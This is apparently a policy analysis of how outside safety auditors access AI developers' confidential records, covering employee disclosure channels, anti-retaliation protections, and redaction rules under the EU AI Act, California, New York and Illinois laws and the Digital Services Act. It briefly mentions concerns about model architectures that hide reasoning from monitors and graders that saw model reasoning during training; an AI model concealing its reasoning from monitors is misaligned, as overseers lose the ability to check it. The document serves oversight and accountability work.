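A developer has legitimate reasons to want a record of what its staff disclose. If a training method turns up at a competitor, the record shows which auditors knew about it. The record also helps the developer prove in court that it took reasonable steps to keep the method secret, and lets it correct employees' factual errors. It can protect employees too, by showing what they did and didn't say. But the developer can get most of these benefits from a list of the secrets the auditor has learned, without immediate access to the names of the employees who revealed them. A neutral third party could hold those names and release them only if there were evidence of a leak.

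Korbak wants companies to give staff clear rules for dealing with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this. It said in October that employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. An employee who can check a written list doesn't have to ask a manager and reveal that she is thinking of talking to an auditor. The list should explicitly allow staff to discuss failed and abandoned tests, the location of logs, and departures from policy.

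The exceptions can be a problem because a trade secret may itself be the safety concern. The dismissed researchers were worried about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A rule against discussing architecture could prevent staff from raising this with an auditor. A better rule would let them say that a new design hides more of the model's reasoning, and by how much, without explaining how the design works.

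A list is less useful to someone who wants to report her own manager, because she may not trust the company to respect it. She needs a confidential channel to the auditor. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies (text in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*), asks for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Such a channel can't run on the developer's devices, which the November assessors use on site, because the developer may be able to read the messages. The auditor also has to avoid exposing her when it uses what she tells it. If only four people knew about the grader check, asking for it by name would narrow the source down to those four. The auditor could instead ask for every check run on graders that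 year.

Random interviews offer similar cover without a special channel. Suppose the training team has 40 members and three of them know about the dropped check. If the auditor interviews 20 members chosen at random, there is about an 88% chance of including at least one of the three. None of them has to volunteer, and the developer can't infer anything from who was interviewed. The developer would have to approve the whole team in advance, though, and keep its own staff out of the interviews.

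Protection from retaliation affects whether employees will speak to auditors at all. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the 2024 letter also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Protecting disclosures to an auditor is a smaller concession for a developer, because the auditor has already promised to keep its secrets. The developer's promise not to retaliate should be in its employment policies as well as the audit contract, since an employee who isn't a party to that contract may be unable to enforce it.

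Retaliation is hard to prove, because an employer can nearly always point to some other breach of the rules. A developer could agree to give written reasons, and to let someone outside the company review the evidence, before it dismisses anyone who has dealt with its auditors in the past year. The reviewer could examine material that neither side can publish. In the October case, this would have let OpenAI support its accusations without revealing the secrets it says it was protecting, and it would have given the three researchers a specific charge to answer.

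## What must companies disclose by law, and what may they withhold?

As of December 2026, no US law in force makes the developer of a leading AI model show its confidential records to an outside safety auditor. Illinois has passed such a law, but the audits it requires don't start until 2028. The European Commission has been able to enforce demands for such records since August 2026. Apollo, METR and Transluce got access to OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement, so contracts set the terms.

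The AI safety laws all let developers withhold some information from the public, on similar grounds. They differ most in whether anyone in government can read what a developer has removed.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 91 lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over documents and information. If those don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or by other technical means.

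If the Commission needs training logs to check a developer's claim that graders never saw its model's reasoning, the developer can't refuse just because the logs are a trade secret. Articles 53 and 55, which set out developers' main duties, require officials to keep any trade secrets they obtain confidential, which assumes developers will hand them over. A developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

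Article 78 of the EU AI Act contains the duty of confidentiality. *Recital 167* applies it to everyone involved in carrying out the act, which would include outside experts. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The EU treaties also bind Commission staff to professional secrecy after they leave, and a company harmed by a leak can sue the EU for damages. A developer that thinks a demand goes too far can challenge it in the EU's courts.

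A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because the act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and a company can claim secrecy with little evidence. The missing definition could well cause long disputes over individual requests. But Article 78 limits what officials may ask for and what they may do with it, and doesn't entitle a company to refuse a necessary request. The post appeared a year before the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, so it isn't evidence of how such disputes end.

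National authorities have narrower rights over high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under *Article 74*, they can see source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the act's requirements, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 74*, authorities can exercise their powers remotely. Such requests are unlikely soon because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

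The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes one way for developers to meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed while Meta refused. Signatories normally have to give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time to test models that may pose systemic risks. They can skip this testing if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluators.

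The Commission's AI Office receives a signatory's full report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the signatory may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The signatory includes an external evaluator's report in its submission to the AI Office only as far as the evaluator's confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict contract could keep that report out until the Commission used its powers to demand it.

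The code also protects evaluators who test models after release. Developers promise not to train on these evaluators' questions without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly. If the developer has no disclosure policy, evaluators normally have to wait no more than 30 days after reporting a finding before publishing it.

An auditor who reveals a secret without permission may have a defence under the EU's trade secrets directive. Article 5 requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim against someone who exposed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the public interest. It also protects freedom of expression. These exceptions don't give an auditor a right to see information, and a company's honest mistake in training a model might not count as wrongdoing. Relying on them to publish is also risky because Article 5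 covers only the remedies in the directive, so they may not stop a claim for breach of contract.

### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. The summaries must include the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the act does not require audits.

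*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) lets a developer redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of a redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These requirements would prohibit unexplained redactions like those OpenAI could make in its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research. But they cover only documents that developers publish to comply with the act, not a report that METR publishes under a contract.

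The developer decides first what it needs to redact. The act doesn't assign anyone to review the redactions, and no agency routinely receives the full text. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, and a court would decide whether a redaction was necessary. The five-year rule preserves the evidence for such a case, but the attorney general has to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary without having seen the removed text.

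The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. For example, a large developer's framework might promise that graders never see a model's reasoning, and the developer might then find that they saw it in 3% of episodes. If it still publicly claims to keep the promise, it can't defend itself by calling the 3% figure confidential. If it had never noticed the error, it could probably rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

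Martinez, writing for a law review, argues that SB 53 puts trade secrets at risk because it lets developers redact the documents they publish but not those they send to the state. The risk seems modest, since an incident report needs little more than a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Developers' summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally could reveal more, but the act exempts both kinds of filing from public-records requests.

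New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version went much further than California's law. It required an annual independent audit and gave two state bodies access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, then signed the first version in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

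The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced those provisions with redaction rules almost identical to California's. Developers keep the unredacted text themselves and don't have to be audited. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors. One of them, SB 813, is a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, for example after lapses in cybersecurity. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire one of these organizations.

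Under SB 813, designated auditing organisations must report every year on their standards, methods and any relevant changes in funding. They may redact trade secrets if they explain why, so an auditor can describe its methods without publishing test questions that developers could train on.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out "covered" AI audits from January 2029, and the state can remove those who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would not cover voluntary assessments like Apollo's. The legislature's summary of earlier drafts listed a ban on disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but its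 summary of the final version does not. Either way, developers would still rely on contracts and trade-secret law if an auditor leaked their information.

### Illinois

Illinois passed the first US law that requires independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets this definition, whichever is later.

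The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict copying, removing material and taking notes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

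The restriction on notes could conflict with the act's requirement that audits follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards call for working papers that another auditor can check, and auditors can't write these from memory. A sensible compromise would be to let the auditor take full notes and keep them in a locked room at the developer's office, sealed so that the developer can't read or change them.

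The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks and public reporting, not whether its models are safe. That part requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor would have to check a promise about graders only if the framework contained one. The required audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents to the state, which is in another part of the act.

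Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but only with redactions, so the state that orders the audit may never read the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

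The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the act as leaving redactions to the developer's discretion. This is probably how it will work day to day, but the act permits only "necessary" redactions, and a court can test whether a redaction was necessary. In the example of the 3% error, the developer could remove the description of the secret training tasks but would struggle to show that it also needed to remove the figure.

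A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a compliant report faces the same maximum penalties as in New York. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who leaks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few organisations may qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

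There is no federal equivalent. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. In September, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how to conduct reviews, so an auditor can't use it to demand a document or contest a redaction. If a federal law or rule later requires equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can let developers comply with that instead.

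### Secrets in government files

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone, including a competitor, request records that a public body holds. A developer therefore has reason to ask what will happen to a secret once a government office has it.

California, New York and Illinois exempt their most sensitive filings from public disclosure. In California and New York, these are incident reports and assessments of the risks from internal use. Illinois also exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted audit reports, if the state ever obtains them, for example through a lawsuit. California's legislature justified its exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not mention commercial harm.

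Officials can still share exempt records within government. In California and Illinois, they may send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor and the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York lets officials decide whether to weigh those risks, but its law keeps the shared copies exempt.

Illinois exempts auditors' working papers only from public-records requests. Unlike papers prepared for PCAOB inspections, they aren't privileged in court, so someone suing a developer could try to subpoena them.

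Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner usually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer that shares test results with a federal agency should get that promise in writing. Agencies normally warn a company before releasing its information, and the company can sue to stop them. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired.

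The European Commission can refuse to release documents if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or undermine an investigation or audit, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such public-interest test. A developer's secrets are therefore slightly less certain to stay confidential with the Commission than with a US agency, although the Commission has to consult the company if it is unclear whether an exception applies.

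All these laws apply to records that a public body holds. Officials who read a full audit report at the developer's office can check the redactions without holding a copy that a competitor could request, though their own notes could still be requested. Illinois could have used this method to let its attorney general read the full report.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audits as part of the same trend. Platforms pay for the audits, as AI developers will in Illinois, but the European regulator has much better access to the results.

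Under Article 37, a platform must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors must maintain professional secrecy, even after the audit ends, but this duty must not hinder the audit or regulators' supervision. Under Article 42, the platform may remove confidential information from the public report, along with anything that would create security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator and explain the removals.

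If the same rule applied to an AI developer that had removed the 3% figure, the regulator would read the figure and could judge the reason for removing it. The Illinois attorney general would see only the redaction and the developer's explanation for it.

Platforms have published these audits since late 2024. The reports show that companies can publish detailed audits of secret systems, but readers can't easily tell from them how much confidential information is missing. In the accounting firm EY's reports on Google's services, for example, the auditors state what they did and concluded for each obligation, but describe much of their evidence only by type, such as an interview with staff or the inspection of a policy. Counting blacked-out passages would understate what the public can't see, because confidential detail that was never in the report doesn't need to be blacked out. The public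 also doesn't receive the statement of reasons, so it can't judge whether the removals were fair.

The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a platform could hardly claim that this rating is a trade secret. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to report what it has done about the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't followed them.

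The act also has a procedure for disputes over secrecy, but it applies to academic researchers, not auditors. Under Article 40, if a platform objects that a vetted researcher's request would expose trade secrets, it must propose another way to provide the data. The national regulator then decides. This procedure is similar to managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention and would suit AI audits well.

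The table compares the main regimes as of December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Who can see unpublished information? | What can the company keep from the public? | Who judges a claim of secrecy? | What follows from misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Commission and experts it appoints | Most of what it gives the Commission | Commission, then the EU's courts | Developer: fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; leak: damages |
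| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | AI Office; external evaluators | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | Developer, but the AI Office sees the full version | The AI Act's penalties, if the developer also breaks the act |
| California SB 53 | In force | State, for incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Trade secrets; security, safety and legal grounds | Developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Developer: up to $1 million per violation |
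| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Auditor; the state gets only a redacted audit report | As in California | As in California | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million; leak by auditor: contract and trade-secret law |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Auditor, Commission and national regulator | Confidential information; security and safety grounds | Platform, but regulators see the full report and its reasons | Platform: fine of up to 6% of turnover |

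The penalties for a large company differ widely. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would risk up to $300 million under the AI Act, and a platform with the same revenue would risk up to $600 million under the Digital Services Act. In Illinois, the highest penalty for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. A developer could easily gain more than that by avoiding embarrassment, so the state laws will work mainly if companies care about being caught.

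### Does trade-secret law block audits?

Trade-secret law blocks very little of what a safety auditor needs. It lets a developer stop others from misusing its secrets, but the developer can still share them with anyone it trusts. OpenAI negotiated the right to withhold intellectual property from Apollo, and Anthropic used a negotiated right when it removed most of METR's best evidence from the November report. Anthropic did not claim that the law required these cuts when it publicly defended them.

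New York's first RAISE Act supports this view. The legislature passed and the governor signed a law that required annual audits and gave the state unredacted access. The state dropped both provisions in negotiations, but trade-secret law had not stopped it from enacting them.

The law sets some limits on what a developer may show an auditor. A developer may hold other companies' secrets, such as a licensed dataset, under agreements that forbid sharing them with outsiders. But confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that a law requires, so a compulsory audit could cover material that a voluntary one can't. Privacy law may also require a developer to remove users' names before handing over their conversations, and only an auditor with clearance may see classified information.

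US law places a separate limit on the government's power to make a company's secrets public. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because this would take the companies' property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, however, the Supreme Court found no such taking for data that Monsanto had submitted knowing that the law allowed its disclosure. Both cases concern disclosure outside the government, so they are little help to a developer that objects to a confidential audit.

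Trade-secret law in both the EU and the United States also generally allows someone who lawfully obtains a product to study how it works. If a developer's terms of service forbid certain tests, that restriction is contractual, and the developer can waive it. Signatories to the code of practice make a similar concession when they promise not to retaliate against evaluators.

An auditor who hears that a developer "can't legally share" a document should ask which law or contract prevents it and who could give permission. The developer can give permission if the secret is its own. If the secret belongs to a supplier, the developer can ask the supplier for permission, and the auditor can report whether the developer asked.
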